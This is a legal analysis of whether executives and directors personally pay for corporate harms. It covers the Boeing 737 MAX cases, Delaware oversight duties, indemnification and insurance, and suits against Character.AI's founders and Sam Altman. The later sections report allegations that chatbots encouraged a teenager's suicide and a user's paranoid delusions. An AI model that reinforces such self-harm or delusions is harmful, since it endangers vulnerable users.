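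The judge agreed with much of their criticism. He wrote in the *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas, 2025) that the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability" to keep passengers safe. He pointed out that prosecutors would now let Boeing hire its own consultant, though a year earlier they had insisted that it could not reform itself without an independent monitor.

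The judge also called the prosecutors' fear of losing at trial "unserious", because Boeing's chief executive and chief legal officer had signed a confession to every element of the crime. Prosecutors had cited Forkner's acquittal as evidence that they might lose. The judge replied that Forkner had presented himself as a scapegoat for the failings of Boeing's corporate culture, which was the target of the case against the company.

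The judge has the stronger argument on this point. Boeing, unlike Forkner, had agreed not to dispute the facts, so a jury in its trial would have seen a confession, which Forkner's jury did not. Forkner's acquittal was still awkward for the prosecution, because a company's guilt depends on the acts of its employees.

He nevertheless dismissed the charge on 6 November 2025. Under binding case law, a judge may not refuse to dismiss a charge merely because he disagrees with prosecutors about the public interest. He would have needed to find that they had acted in bad faith, such as for a bribe, had offered no real reasons, or had violated the families' rights.

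### How the families' challenge ended

The families' rights came from the Crime Victims' Rights Act, a federal law that entitles victims to confer with prosecutors and to be told in good time about plea bargains and deferred prosecution agreements. The Justice Department had originally decided that the passengers were not legally victims, because the crime was deceiving the FAA. In October 2022 Judge O'Connor ruled that they were, because Boeing's conspiracy had directly harmed them. He later found that the department had broken the law by not consulting their families, but concluded that he had no power to undo the agreement. In December 2023 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, refused to intervene because it was too early.

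After the dismissal, some of the families returned to the Fifth Circuit. On 31 March 2026, three judges ruled against them on every point. The judges held that the complaint about the 2021 agreement no longer mattered because Boeing's breach had released prosecutors from it. They also held that a video call in May 2025 had been enough consultation about the new agreement, and that the Act did not allow an appeals court to review whether dismissing the charge was a good decision.

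Paul Cassell, the law professor who represents these families, called the ruling a "bait-and-switch" in *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026). The court had told the families in 2023 that they were too early, and now it told them that they were too late. The criticism is fair about the 2021 agreement, because judges had found that prosecutors violated the families' rights, but the families never obtained a remedy. Boeing's own breach had put that agreement beyond challenge. The families asked the full court to reconsider, arguing that companies could exploit this "mootness" loophole (Chiem, *737 Max Families Ask Full 5th Circ. To Weigh DOJ-Boeing Deal*, 2026).

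Cassell's complaint about the order of events in 2025 is weaker. He argued that the department had never before signed a binding promise before asking a court for permission to dismiss. The judges cited two cases in which prosecutors had made their promise first. One is a poor comparison because prosecutors had not yet charged anyone, but the other is closer.

The court refused to rehear the case on 22 May 2026 and issued an amended opinion. Its final order followed on 18 June, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. The Boeing Company*. Even a complete victory for the families would not have put an executive on trial, because the Act gives victims a right to be heard about a prosecution but does not let them require prosecutors to charge anyone.

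### Dennis Muilenburg's settlement

Dennis Muilenburg was Boeing's chief executive during both crashes. The only government action against him personally came from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces laws that protect investors. It concerned two sets of public statements made after the Lion Air crash.

The first was a press release in November 2018, which Muilenburg edited and approved. According to the SEC (2022), it highlighted parts of an Indonesian report that suggested pilot error and poor maintenance had contributed to the crash. It also called the MAX "as safe as any airplane that has ever flown the skies". It did not mention that an internal review had found MCAS to be an ongoing safety issue, or that Boeing had begun to redesign it.

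The second statement came about six weeks after the Ethiopian crash, when Muilenburg told analysts and reporters that nothing had slipped through the certification process, although he knew of information that called parts of it into question.

In September 2022 Muilenburg agreed to pay $1 million and Boeing $200 million, without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. The money went towards a fund for investors rather than to the families of the people who died.

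The SEC had a much easier task than the criminal prosecutors. Muilenburg had approved one statement and made the other himself, so the SEC did not have to trace a decision through several layers of management. It also found only that he had been negligent, which is enough for some civil violations of securities law, whereas a criminal fraud charge would have required proof that he intended to deceive. The settlement did not concern how Boeing had designed the plane or obtained approval for it.

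### Why senior people were out of reach

Prosecutors' narrow definition of the crime did most to protect senior managers. They accused Boeing of conspiring to deceive one group of FAA officials about one piece of software, in order to influence one decision about training. To convict an executive of that conspiracy, they would have had to prove that he or she knew about the deception and joined in it. An executive who pressed for a cheap plane and minimal training would not be guilty merely because a subordinate lied to achieve those goals. Forkner's jury heard that he felt pressure to cut costs, but according to the Seattle Times article, the trial never examined management's instruction to keep training to a minimum.

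Prosecutors had reason to choose this theory, because deceiving a federal agency is plainly a crime and they had Forkner's messages. Federal law has no general crime of designing an unsafe airliner, and the responsible corporate officer doctrine does not cover it. A manslaughter case would also have been difficult because the deaths occurred in Indonesia and Ethiopia. Judge O'Connor's finding that the deception caused the deaths does not change this, because he was deciding who counted as a victim, which did not require proof beyond a reasonable doubt.

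The families object that prosecutors investigated too narrowly because their legal theory was narrow. When Boeing offered to plead guilty in 2024, it agreed with prosecutors on 55 facts. The families responded with a *Proposed Alternative Statement of Facts* (2024), which added many more. Prosecutors negotiate the facts in a settlement with the company, which has little reason to volunteer any that incriminate its leaders. Such facts may not have existed, but their absence from the agreements is poor evidence that executives did nothing wrong.

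Even if prosecutors had focused on the design, they would have faced the problem of delegated certification. The FAA had long allowed Boeing to choose some of its own employees to do much of the agency's checking as the FAA's representatives. The House committee found that some of these employees knew about a troubling simulator test but did not tell the FAA. In the test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected activation of MCAS, an outcome the pilot considered catastrophic.

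Delegation makes it harder to prove that anyone deceived the regulator about the design. If a Boeing engineer checks a system for the FAA and knows its faults, a manager can argue that the FAA's reviewer already had the information. Delegation mattered less in Forkner's case because FAA employees themselves made the decision about training.

Knowledge was divided at both Boeing and the FAA. Boeing's engineers and some FAA officials knew that MCAS operated at low speeds. The FAA's training officials did not, and Forkner said he didn't either. A senior manager who knew that colleagues had told the FAA about the change could honestly have assumed that the whole agency knew. Prosecutors counted that disclosure in Boeing's favour in 2021, and any executive on trial would have cited it as a defence. To overcome that defence, prosecutors would have needed evidence that the executive knew which officials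 had not been told and wanted to keep them uninformed.

The deadlines for charging individuals also passed. Prosecutors generally have five years to bring a federal charge, or six for securities fraud. They indicted Forkner about a month before the fifth anniversary of his message about the simulator. Even counted from the second crash, the five years ended in March 2024, two months before prosecutors declared Boeing in breach. Six years from Muilenburg's remarks to analysts and reporters ended in spring 2025, just before the non-prosecution agreement.

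The time limit did not protect Boeing in the same way. Charging the company in 2021 stopped the limit from running, and in 2025 Boeing agreed to give prosecutors more time if it broke the new agreement. Neither step changed the limit for anyone who worked there. Exceptions exist, for example if a suspect agrees to an extension or a conspiracy continues for longer, but a new charge over the original deception is now very unlikely.

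The settlements never gave individuals immunity. Prosecutors stated in the 2025 agreement that it "does not provide any protection against prosecution of any individuals", and they had charged Forkner nine months after the 2021 agreement. The settlements affected executives indirectly, because prosecutors gave up some of their power to press Boeing for evidence about its leaders by settling with the company first. Boeing had promised to cooperate, but it already had the deal it wanted. Prosecutors had also written that senior management did not facilitate the misconduct, so they would have had to explain why they had changed their minds if they later charged a senior manager.

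To build a better case against a senior executive, prosecutors would probably have needed a document showing that the executive knew what the training officials had not heard. They have never said publicly whether they looked for one without finding it or stopped looking once Boeing agreed to pay.

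## What can shareholders recover from directors, and who ends up paying?

Boeing's shareholders had more success against its leaders than prosecutors did. They accused the directors of failing to supervise the safety of the 737 MAX, and the case settled in 2021 for $237.5 million. The directors' insurers paid the full amount, and the money went to Boeing because this was a derivative suit, which shareholders bring on the company's behalf.

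The suit relied on the oversight duty, which requires directors and officers to make a good-faith effort to monitor the company's central legal and safety risks. Judges in Delaware, where most large American companies incorporate, developed this duty.

### The Caremark standard

Caremark, a health care company, had paid about $250 million over accusations that it rewarded doctors for sending it patients. Its shareholders sued the directors for failing to prevent this. The only question before Chancellor Allen in *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation* (1996) was whether to approve a settlement under which the directors paid nothing. He approved it because he thought the claims were weak, but he also explained what would have made them stronger.

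Delaware's Supreme Court adopted his reasoning in Stone v. Ritter (2006). Directors can breach the duty by making no effort to set up a system that brings the company's main risks to their attention, or by having such a system and consciously ignoring its warnings, which lawyers call red flags. In either case, shareholders must prove bad faith, meaning the directors knew they were not doing their job. Allen's example of bad faith was an "utter failure to attempt to assure a reasonable information and reporting system exists". He called the claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff to win on.

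Suppose the board of a heater company receives a quarterly report on fires caused by its heaters. The report is badly designed and leaves out half the fires, and the directors misread the rest. An oversight claim against them would probably fail because they tried to monitor the fires, even though they did it carelessly. The claim would be much stronger if they had never asked for any information about fires.

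The shareholders also face a procedural obstacle. The claim belongs to the company, so the board normally decides whether to bring it. Sidley's *Bad Investments, Not Bad Faith* explains that a shareholder who sues without first asking the board to do so must show that asking would have been futile because at least half the directors could not decide impartially. The complaint must support this with specific facts, and the shareholder has no power to question witnesses at that stage. Shareholders get such facts mainly from company records, which a Delaware statute lets them inspect.

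### Blue Bell's ice cream

In early 2015, listeria in Blue Bell's ice cream killed three people. The company recalled all its products, stopped production and laid off more than a third of its workforce. It then ran short of cash and had to accept an investment that diluted the existing shareholders, one of whom sued.

According to the complaint, inspectors had found problems at the company's plants from 2009, including condensation dripping into cartons and ice cream wafers. The company had five positive tests for listeria in 2013 and ten in 2014. Managers knew, but nothing in the board minutes showed that they had told the directors. The directors heard good news, such as an outside sanitation audit that "went well". Two days after the first recall, the directors discussed the problem, then left the response to management.

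The trial judge dismissed the suit, reasoning that Blue Bell did have safety controls and that the shareholder was really complaining that they had not worked. Chief Justice Strine, writing for a unanimous court in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), disagreed because he was looking for controls at the board level. Blue Bell made a single product, so food safety was one of its central compliance issues, yet the complaint alleged that the board had no food safety committee, no regular time for discussing the subject and no rule requiring managers to report on it. A court could infer from those facts that the directors had consciously failed to try to oversee food safety.

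The shareholder also wanted the company to sue Paul Kruse, its chief executive. The trial judge had counted seven directors who might not be impartial about suing him, one short of the number required. Strine added an eighth, W.J. Rankin, who owed his whole career at Blue Bell to Kruse's father. The Kruse family had also led a campaign that raised more than $450,000 to name a university building after Rankin.

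These rulings only allowed the case to continue, and no court found that the directors had breached their duty. Pusey (2020), in *Blue Bell Settles Investor Lawsuit for $60M*, reports a settlement with investors in a partnership linked to the company. Most of the settlement's value came from cancelling a $45.2 million loan from Blue Bell to the partnership, and $15 million was cash.

Prosecutors also charged Kruse with seven felonies, alleging that he had tried to hide from customers what the company knew about the contamination, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. Blue Bell agreed to plead guilty and pay a total of $19.35 million. The jury at Kruse's trial in August 2022 could not agree on a verdict. Prosecutors then dropped the fraud charges in exchange for a guilty plea to distributing adulterated food, the Insurance Journal reported. John Park and the DeCosters committed the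 same misdemeanour. Kruse paid a $100,000 fine, and Food Processing's *Ex-Blue Bell CEO Avoids Jail for Deadly 2014 Outbreak* confirms that the deal included no prison time.

### Boeing's board

The complaint against Boeing's directors closely resembled the one against Blue Bell's. Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn summarised its allegations when she refused to dismiss the main claim in *In re Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021). According to the complaint, no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety. The audit committee dealt with risk in general, but never mentioned safety in connection with the 737 MAX from the plane's development until its grounding in 2019. A former director had remarked that the board "doesn't have any tools to oversee" safety.

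The board's first call about the Lion Air crash was optional for directors. In February 2019 they decided to delay their own investigation. Dennis Muilenburg, the chief executive, emailed them when he chose to. He told them that the plane was safe and blamed pilots and maintenance crews, and they did not press him. They first heard a presentation from the heads of engineering and safety for commercial aircraft in April 2019, after both crashes.

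Boeing's lawyers pointed out that the board had followed the FAA's long review of the plane. Zurn replied that the board had done so to track production schedules and revenue, and that satisfying a regulator does not show that directors have a safety system of their own. She also found enough in the complaint to infer that the directors knew their oversight was inadequate. The first crash was also a red flag, and the complaint alleged that the directors ignored it.

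She dismissed the claims against Boeing's officers, including Muilenburg in his role as chief executive, because the shareholders had not shown that the board was incapable of pursuing them itself. She also dismissed a claim that the directors should not have let Muilenburg retire with his unvested shares.

The parties settled within two months for $237.5 million. Under the terms quoted in The D&O Diary's *Boeing Air Crash Derivative Lawsuit Settles for $237.5 Million* (2021), only the insurers had to pay. Boeing also agreed to create an ombudsman role to hear employees' concerns and to add a director with experience in aviation, engineering or product safety. A judge approved the deal in February 2022. *Chancery OKs Record $237.5M Boeing 737 Max Damage Deal* (Montgomery, 2022) puts Boeing's losses from the crashes at about $22.5 billion, so the settlement recovered about 1% of them.

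The shareholders' lawyers could ask for up to $29.7 million of the settlement. That would leave about 35 cents for each of Boeing's roughly 590 million shares at the time, and the company kept that money rather than paying it out to shareholders. The new safety measures were probably worth more to most shareholders than the cash.

K&L Gates' *Approval of US$237.5 Million Settlement in Boeing Derivative Action* (2022) presents the case as proof of how useful the right to inspect company records can be. Shareholders can cite board minutes that never mention safety as evidence that the board never discussed it.

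### McDonald's and the duty of officers

*Caremark* was about directors, but in *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation* (2023), Vice Chancellor Laster held that officers have an oversight duty too. Stockholders accused David Fairhurst, the company's head of human resources, of ignoring signs of widespread sexual harassment, including two rounds of complaints to a federal agency, a walkout in more than 30 cities and a strike in ten. Fairhurst had harassed employees himself, and Laster thought it reasonable to infer that an officer who had done so would consciously ignore similar behaviour by others.

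The chief executive's oversight duty covers the whole company. Other officers must set up reporting systems and deal with red flags within their own areas, and report serious problems to their superiors. An officer who receives credible information that the company is breaking the law may not dismiss it just because it concerns another department. Officers, like directors, are liable for oversight failures only if they acted in bad faith.

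The ruling had little practical effect on Fairhurst. Simpson Thacher's *Delaware Chancery Court Dismisses McDonald's Derivative Lawsuit On Demand Futility Grounds* (2023) reports that Laster dismissed the whole suit on 1 March 2023. Once the directors learned of the problem, they had responded with steps that included revising policies and hiring outside experts. BCLP's *Recent Delaware Cases Clarify Caremark Oversight Duties for Directors and Executive Officers* quotes Laster's view that even a "grossly negligent" response would not amount to bad faith. Because the directors faced no serious risk of liability themselves, they could decide impartially whether to sue Fairhurst, and the shareholders had never asked them to. Duane Morris, a law firm, gives the same explanation for why Fairhurst avoided liability.

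An officer is therefore often safer from shareholder suits when the board was not at fault, because the board then keeps control of the claim and may prefer not to sue a former colleague.

### Waivers and recent changes to Delaware law

Shareholders concentrate on bad faith because most large companies have waived claims for anything less. In Smith v. Van Gorkom (1985), Delaware's Supreme Court held directors personally liable for gross negligence after they approved the sale of their company at a two-hour meeting. The next year, the state legislature allowed companies to waive such damages in their charters.

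In 2022 Delaware let companies extend these waivers to senior officers. The officers' waivers do not cover derivative suits, so an officer could still owe the company damages for a grossly negligent decision when a director would owe nothing. However, the headnotes to Laster's ruling describe gross negligence in Delaware company law as conduct akin to recklessness, and harder to prove than criminal negligence.

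Further amendments in March 2025 made derivative suits harder to prepare. Shareholders who inspect company records can now generally obtain only formal documents, such as minutes and papers prepared for the board, and mostly from the previous three years. To get more, they need a compelling reason and strong evidence. A complaint like the one against Blue Bell, based on what board minutes left out, would still be possible, but shareholders might find it harder to get informal emails like some of those in the Boeing case. The same amendments protect controlling shareholders from damages for carelessness, including any founder who controls an AI developer through shares.

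### How the duty applies to AI developers

A company that earns nearly all its revenue from AI models resembles Blue Bell in depending on one product. If a model caused a disaster, shareholders would ask whether a board committee was responsible for safety, how often it met and whether managers had to show it bad test results. A developer that left safety oversight entirely to its research staff would be in a weak legal position, even if the staff were good.

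The comparison is limited because food and aircraft are heavily regulated, and both Strine and Zurn relied on that. Delaware judges have been much less willing to hold directors liable for misjudging an ordinary business risk. In 2009, one dismissed most of a suit, including the oversight claim, against Citigroup's directors over its losses on subprime mortgages. Shareholders would have a better case if an AI system had broken into other companies' computers than if a lawful product had harmed its users in a way nobody expected. If the directors had heard about a danger, discussed it seriously and lawfully released the model anyway, they would probably not be liable under the oversight duty.

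Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, apply *Caremark* and *Marchand* to companies that use AI agents. They believe that staff at most organisations already use agents without permission, and argue that directors ought to know about the resulting harm. That may be right in Australia, whose statutes and cases they rely on for much of their argument. In Delaware, directors aren't liable merely because they ought to have known. But a director who has heard about unauthorised agents and deliberately asks no questions is much closer to bad faith.

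OpenAI's main business and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, companies whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct. The Delaware statute creates very little new liability for directors who get this balance wrong. Only shareholders, not members of the public, can sue to enforce it, and they generally need to hold at least 2% of the shares (or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less). A director who makes an informed and disinterested decision satisfies the duty unless no person of sound judgment would have approved it. Getting the balance wrong does not count as bad faith, so the company can waive damages for it, unless the director had a conflict of interest or the company's charter provides otherwise. Directors still have the ordinary oversight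 duty.

OpenAI's directors also have obligations that most directors do not. When Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, agreed in October 2025 not to oppose the company's restructuring, her conditions included a safety committee at its non-profit parent with the power to halt the release of a model. On questions of safety and security, the directors of the business must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' returns. The committee would make it hard to argue that OpenAI had no safety oversight, so shareholders would have to show that the people overseeing safety ignored what they learned.

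Jennings's department is now investigating OpenAI and has served it with an investigative subpoena after an intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Baker, 2026, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*). California's attorney general had already subpoenaed OpenAI, according to a report a month earlier (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). A subpoena is a demand for information and does not mean that anyone has found a violation.

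The Delaware inquiry is separate from any shareholder suit, but it could affect one. A subpoena about a security failure is a red flag that a board can't plausibly claim to have missed. If OpenAI's directors investigate and make changes, they will be in much the same position as the McDonald's board, even if the changes turn out to be inadequate. If they do nothing and a similar incident follows, shareholders will be able to show when the board was warned.

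### What the company can pay

If an individual loses, the first source of money is indemnification, in which the company covers its people's legal costs or damages. Delaware allows this when the person acted in good faith and reasonably believed that the conduct was in the company's interests, or at least not against them. In a criminal case, the person must also have had no reasonable cause to think the conduct was unlawful. If these conditions are met, the company can pay legal fees, damages, settlements and even fines. A conviction does not automatically rule out indemnification, so a company could lawfully pay the fine of an officer convicted under the responsible corporate officer doctrine without proof that the officer knew of the violation.

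Companies also usually promise to pay directors' and officers' lawyers while a case is still running. In return, they must agree to repay the money if they turn out not to qualify for it. A director or senior officer who wins is entitled to have the company pay the costs.

The rules are stricter in a derivative suit. Delaware lets the company cover a person's legal fees but not a judgment or settlement, because the company would be paying itself. If a judge finds the person liable to the company, the company needs the court's permission to cover even the fees. The SEC's usual settlement terms also forbid an individual from recovering a civil penalty from an employer or insurer.

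Ordinary employees in California have stronger protection. Section 2802 of the state's Labor Code requires an employer to cover an employee's necessary expenses and losses that result directly from doing the job. This includes losses from following the employer's unlawful instructions, unless the employee believed at the time that they were unlawful. An employee cannot waive this right. A software engineer whose honest mistake injures a customer can therefore make the employer cover the resulting losses, but an engineer who knowingly helps falsify a safety test probably cannot.

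The word "necessary" limits what an employer must pay. In Carter v. Entercom Sacramento (2013), a family sued a radio station and its staff after a contestant died in a water-drinking competition. One employee refused the lawyer the station's insurer offered and hired his own. A California appeals court held that the station did not have to pay for his lawyer because he had not needed to hire one.

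If the employer goes bankrupt, an employee with a right to be repaid has to claim alongside its other creditors.

### What insurers pay

Directors' and officers' (D&O) insurance covers much of what the company cannot. One part of a typical policy repays the company for indemnifying its directors and officers. Another part, known as Side A, pays them directly when the company is insolvent or the law forbids it to pay. Side A makes large derivative settlements possible. Delaware lets companies buy insurance even for liabilities they could not indemnify, and since 2022 it has let them provide that insurance through an insurance company they own, with some restrictions.

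D&O policies usually exclude claims for bodily injury. A customer who is burned and sues the manager of a heater company would instead seek payment under the company's general liability policy, which normally covers managers and other employees for what they do at work. Boeing's D&O insurers paid despite the deaths because the shareholders were claiming for the company's financial losses.

The policies also exclude fraud, deliberate crimes and illegal profits, but most apply this exclusion only after a final judgment that the person committed the wrongdoing. A settlement produces no such judgment. Both sides therefore have a strong reason to settle, because a finding of bad faith at trial might leave directors without cover and shareholders with a judgment that the insurers refuse to pay. In July 2025 Mark Zuckerberg and other current and former Meta directors settled an oversight suit over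 users' privacy on the second day of the trial.

Whether insurance can cover an executive's deliberate wrongdoing also depends on state law. In RSUI v. Murdock (2021), Delaware's Supreme Court rejected an insurer's argument that public policy forbids insurance for an executive's fraud. California, by contrast, prohibits insurers from covering losses caused by the insured person's wilful acts.

| What the individual owes | Can the company pay? | Can an insurer pay? |
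|---|---|---|
| Legal fees during a case | Usually, if the person agrees to repay them if disqualified | Usually |
| Damages to an injured customer | Yes, if the person acted in good faith | Usually, under a general liability policy |
| Settlement of a derivative suit | No | Yes, under Side A |
| Judgment in a derivative suit for bad faith | No | Perhaps, depending on the exclusion and state law |
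| Civil penalty in an SEC settlement | Not under the SEC's usual terms | Not under the SEC's usual terms |
| Criminal fine | Sometimes, if the person had no reason to think the conduct unlawful | Rarely |

Insurers have begun to exclude AI-related claims from some policies. In 2025 W. R. Berkley, an American insurer, drafted an exclusion for D&O and similar policies that removes cover for claims arising from the actual or alleged use, deployment or development of AI. Verisk, which writes standard wording for American insurers, offered optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. Such a clause might remove only part of an ordinary company's cover, but Berkley's wording could remove nearly all of an AI developer's D&O cover. Insurers do not have to use these clauses, and a large developer can bargain over them, so directors can't tell whether they are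 covered without reading their own policy.

### How often directors pay with their own money

*Outside Director Liability* (Black, Cheffins and Klausner, 2006) looked for every case since 1980 in which outside directors of American public companies, meaning directors who were not also executives, had paid damages or settlements with their own money. It found 13 in about 25 years. The best known were Enron, where ten former directors paid $13 million, and WorldCom, where twelve paid about $25 million. Both companies had collapsed after huge accounting frauds. The paper concludes that outside directors who do their job badly risk losing time and reputation far more than their own money.

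That finding does not cover executives, who are more likely to have taken part in the wrongdoing. Klausner, Hegland and Goforth (2013) later found that individuals also seldom contributed to settlements of investor class actions. Nobody seems to have repeated the full search for the years since 2005, but the largest derivative settlements fit the same pattern. Insurers paid all of the $175 million settlement over the drug distributor McKesson's opioid sales and paid $240 million over Wells Fargo's fake customer accounts, according to Saxena White (2020), a law firm for the shareholders. Insurers also funded a $60 million settlement by Tesla's directors over its purchase of a solar company, the Associated Press reported, although Elon Musk did not join the settlement and went to trial.

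Individuals are more likely to pay when they have personally received something they can return. David Smith, the executive chairman of Sinclair Broadcast Group, agreed to repay $4.36 million in stock awards, according to Berman Tabacco's *Court Approves Settlement in Sinclair Broadcast Group Derivative Action*. In 2023 Tesla's directors agreed to return pay worth about $735 million after shareholders accused them of overpaying themselves. In an oversight claim over a dangerous product, by contrast, the directors have usually gained little beyond their normal pay.

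Black and his co-authors thought outside directors were most at risk when the company was insolvent, its insurance was too small to cover the claim, and the directors were wealthy and clearly at fault. An AI accident could bring those conditions together more easily than most corporate failures. If the damages bankrupted the developer, it could no longer indemnify its directors, and if its insurers had also excluded AI, the directors would have to pay for their lawyers and any settlement themselves.

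## What has happened when AI company leaders were sued?

As of early December 2026, no court appears to have found an AI executive personally liable for harm caused by a product. Families and three states have sued either the founders of Character.AI, a chatbot app, or Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The first of these cases settled before the judge decided whether the court had jurisdiction over the founders.

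### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas worked at Google on LaMDA, an early conversational AI model. In 2021 Google refused their request to release it, and that November they left to start Character Technologies. Its app, Character.AI, lets people chat with invented characters. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, began using it in April 2023 and took his own life in February 2024. Google rehired both founders that August as part of a $2.7 billion deal to license their company's model. In October Sewell's mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, both founders and Google in a federal court in Florida. Her claims included product liability, negligence, wrongful death and deceptive trade practices.

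All the defendants asked Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida to dismiss the suit. Her *Order* (2025) let most of it proceed. She was not prepared to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech under the First Amendment. She also treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design, such as its failure to check users' ages, rather than the ideas in its conversations.

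The founders also argued that a Florida court had no personal jurisdiction over them, meaning no power to decide a case against them, because they did not live there. Plaintiffs usually answer this objection by pointing to something the defendant did in the state or aimed at it. Garcia's lawyers conceded that neither Florida's statute on out-of-state defendants nor the Constitution gave the court jurisdiction on that basis. They relied instead on an exception under which the court's power over the company would extend to the founders if they were merely its alter egos.

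This exception requires the same facts as veil piercing. Under Florida law, Garcia had to allege that the founders dominated the company so completely that it had no independent existence, that they used it for a fraudulent or improper purpose, and that this misuse caused the injury. Her complaint never used the phrase "alter ego", but it alleged that the founders personally coded and designed much of the model, that they formed the company to get around Google's safety rules, and that their return to Google left "a shell of a company".

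The judge thought these allegations "conceivably could support" the theory. She denied the founders' motion for now and gave Garcia 90 days to gather evidence about jurisdiction, after which the founders could refile the motion.

The founders also argued that the complaint did not show they had taken part in or directed any negligence, as the personal participation rule requires. The judge let the negligence claims proceed without ruling on the founders' own conduct. She explained in a footnote that if she had jurisdiction over them at all, it would be because the law treated the company's acts as theirs. If the alter-ego theory had failed, the Florida claims against the founders would probably have ended whatever they had personally done, because Garcia's lawyers had given up the other grounds for jurisdiction.

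She was also more tolerant of vague pleading than the federal judge who dismissed the claims against Mark Zuckerberg. The founders called the complaint a "hodgepodge" that did not explain which facts supported which claims against whom. Garcia's lawyers replied that all the defendants had designed and marketed the app together, so separate counts were unnecessary. The judge found the complaint "not a model of clarity" but clear enough. She held that the defendants owed Sewell a duty of care because they had released an app that created a foreseeable risk, and she did not distinguish between the company and its founders.

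The judge only postponed deciding whether the court had jurisdiction over the founders, but *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025), by Garcia's lawyers at Tech Justice Law, says the court has jurisdiction over them because of their "personal involvement in the product at issue".

She never had to make it, because she agreed to settle with the company, both founders and Google. Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* reports that a court filing of 7 January 2026 showed the agreement. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the judge dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the case for good cause. One of the law firms involved told Legal Newsline that by 13 January it had settled all its claims against the company, the founders and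 Google over harm to children. The parties did not publish the terms, so outsiders cannot tell whether either founder paid anything.

### Kentucky's case against the same founders

Kentucky's attorney general, Russell Coleman, sued Character Technologies and both founders on 8 January 2026, the day after that filing. The families' settlement did not stop him, because the state was not a party to it. The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) accuses all three of breaking state consumer protection and privacy laws and of profiting unjustly from children's data and subscription fees. Coleman wants $2,000 for each wilful violation, repayment of the profits and an order to stop the violations. The order would have little effect on the founders, who no longer run the company, but the payments could affect them significantly.

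Unlike Garcia's lawyers, Kentucky bases its argument for jurisdiction mainly on the founders' own actions. It alleges that they released the app nationwide and expected people in Kentucky to use it. The founders could reply that they did not target Kentucky specifically.

The state alleges that each founder coded and designed a substantial part of the model and supervised staff. It also alleges that Shazeer had authority over safety, the user interface and data collection, and approved the release. The complaint quotes a 2023 interview in which he described the plan as "launch as fast as we can". De Freitas had earlier developed another chatbot, Meena, which Google also declined to release.

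These facts fit the personal participation rule much better than a job title does, because writing the software and approving its release are acts. To prove negligence, Kentucky will still have to show that releasing the app without better safeguards was unreasonable, given what the founders knew.

Other parts of the complaint are weaker. It makes the same allegation about each man, that he "formulated, directed, controlled, had the authority to control, or participated in" the company's conduct. Because of the "or", that would be true of almost any chief executive. A paragraph about De Freitas attributes the injuries to "Shazeer's personal decisions", apparently because the drafters copied it from the section on Shazeer.

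The complaint's dates also conflict. Kentucky alleges that Google decided not to release LaMDA after one of its engineers publicly claimed in June 2022 that the model was sentient, and that the founders left despite knowing of Google's concerns. But the complaint dates their company to 2021. The founders could not have known about the controversy when they left Google, although they could have known about it when they launched the app in September 2022.

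Garcia alleged in her complaint that Google employees had earlier worried that users might "ascribe too much meaning" to a chatbot's words, which is close to what she said happened to her son. A warning about the same danger that later hurts someone is far better evidence against an executive than a general worry about safety.

The founders can answer that Google's caution does not make their own decision unreasonable. In the 2023 interview, Shazeer said large companies worried about products that "can say anything" and had to weigh the risks against the potential gains. He could have meant risks to a company's reputation as easily as danger to children.

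Kentucky also expects the defendants to raise Section 230, the federal law that protects online services from liability for what other people post. It argues that a chatbot's words are not a third party's content, because they come from a system that the defendants built and trained. No court appears to have ruled on the founders' liability in this case.

### Families against Sam Altman

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI, Altman and unnamed employees in San Francisco that August. California lets plaintiffs sue people whose names they do not yet know and identify them later. According to MLex's *Artificial Intelligence* portfolio, the parents argue under both strict liability and negligence that ChatGPT had a defective design and lacked proper warnings. They are also suing for wrongful death and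 under the state's Unfair Competition Law.

The main allegation against Altman concerns GPT-4o, the model Raine used. Raine's parents allege that OpenAI moved the model's launch up to May 2024 to get ahead of Google and compressed months of safety testing into a week. They also allege that Altman personally overruled safety staff who asked for more time.

OpenAI denied in November 2025 that ChatGPT had caused Raine's death. It argued that he had been at risk for years, that he had broken its terms of use by bypassing safeguards, and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. This account of the cause would help Altman if a jury accepted it, but it does not address the allegation that he overruled his staff.

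Two more suits arose from the deaths of a mother and son. In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself at their home in Connecticut. In December her executor sued OpenAI and Altman in a California state court, alleging that Altman had overridden safety objections and rushed GPT-4o to market. Later that month Soelberg's estate also sued OpenAI and Altman in federal court in San Francisco.

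Both estates allege that ChatGPT encouraged Soelberg's delusion that his mother was plotting against him. Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* reports that the two estates' legal claims are the same and closely resemble the Raines'. It also quotes the allegation in the federal case that OpenAI "rushed through or ignored" its safety procedures before releasing GPT-4o. That allegation is about the company's conduct, so the estate will have to connect it to Altman himself.

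In March 2026 the defendants asked the federal court to dismiss or pause the case brought by Soelberg's estate because the state case was similar. Chief Judge Richard Seeborg refused because he doubted that the state case would resolve the federal one. He did not consider whether Altman was at fault.

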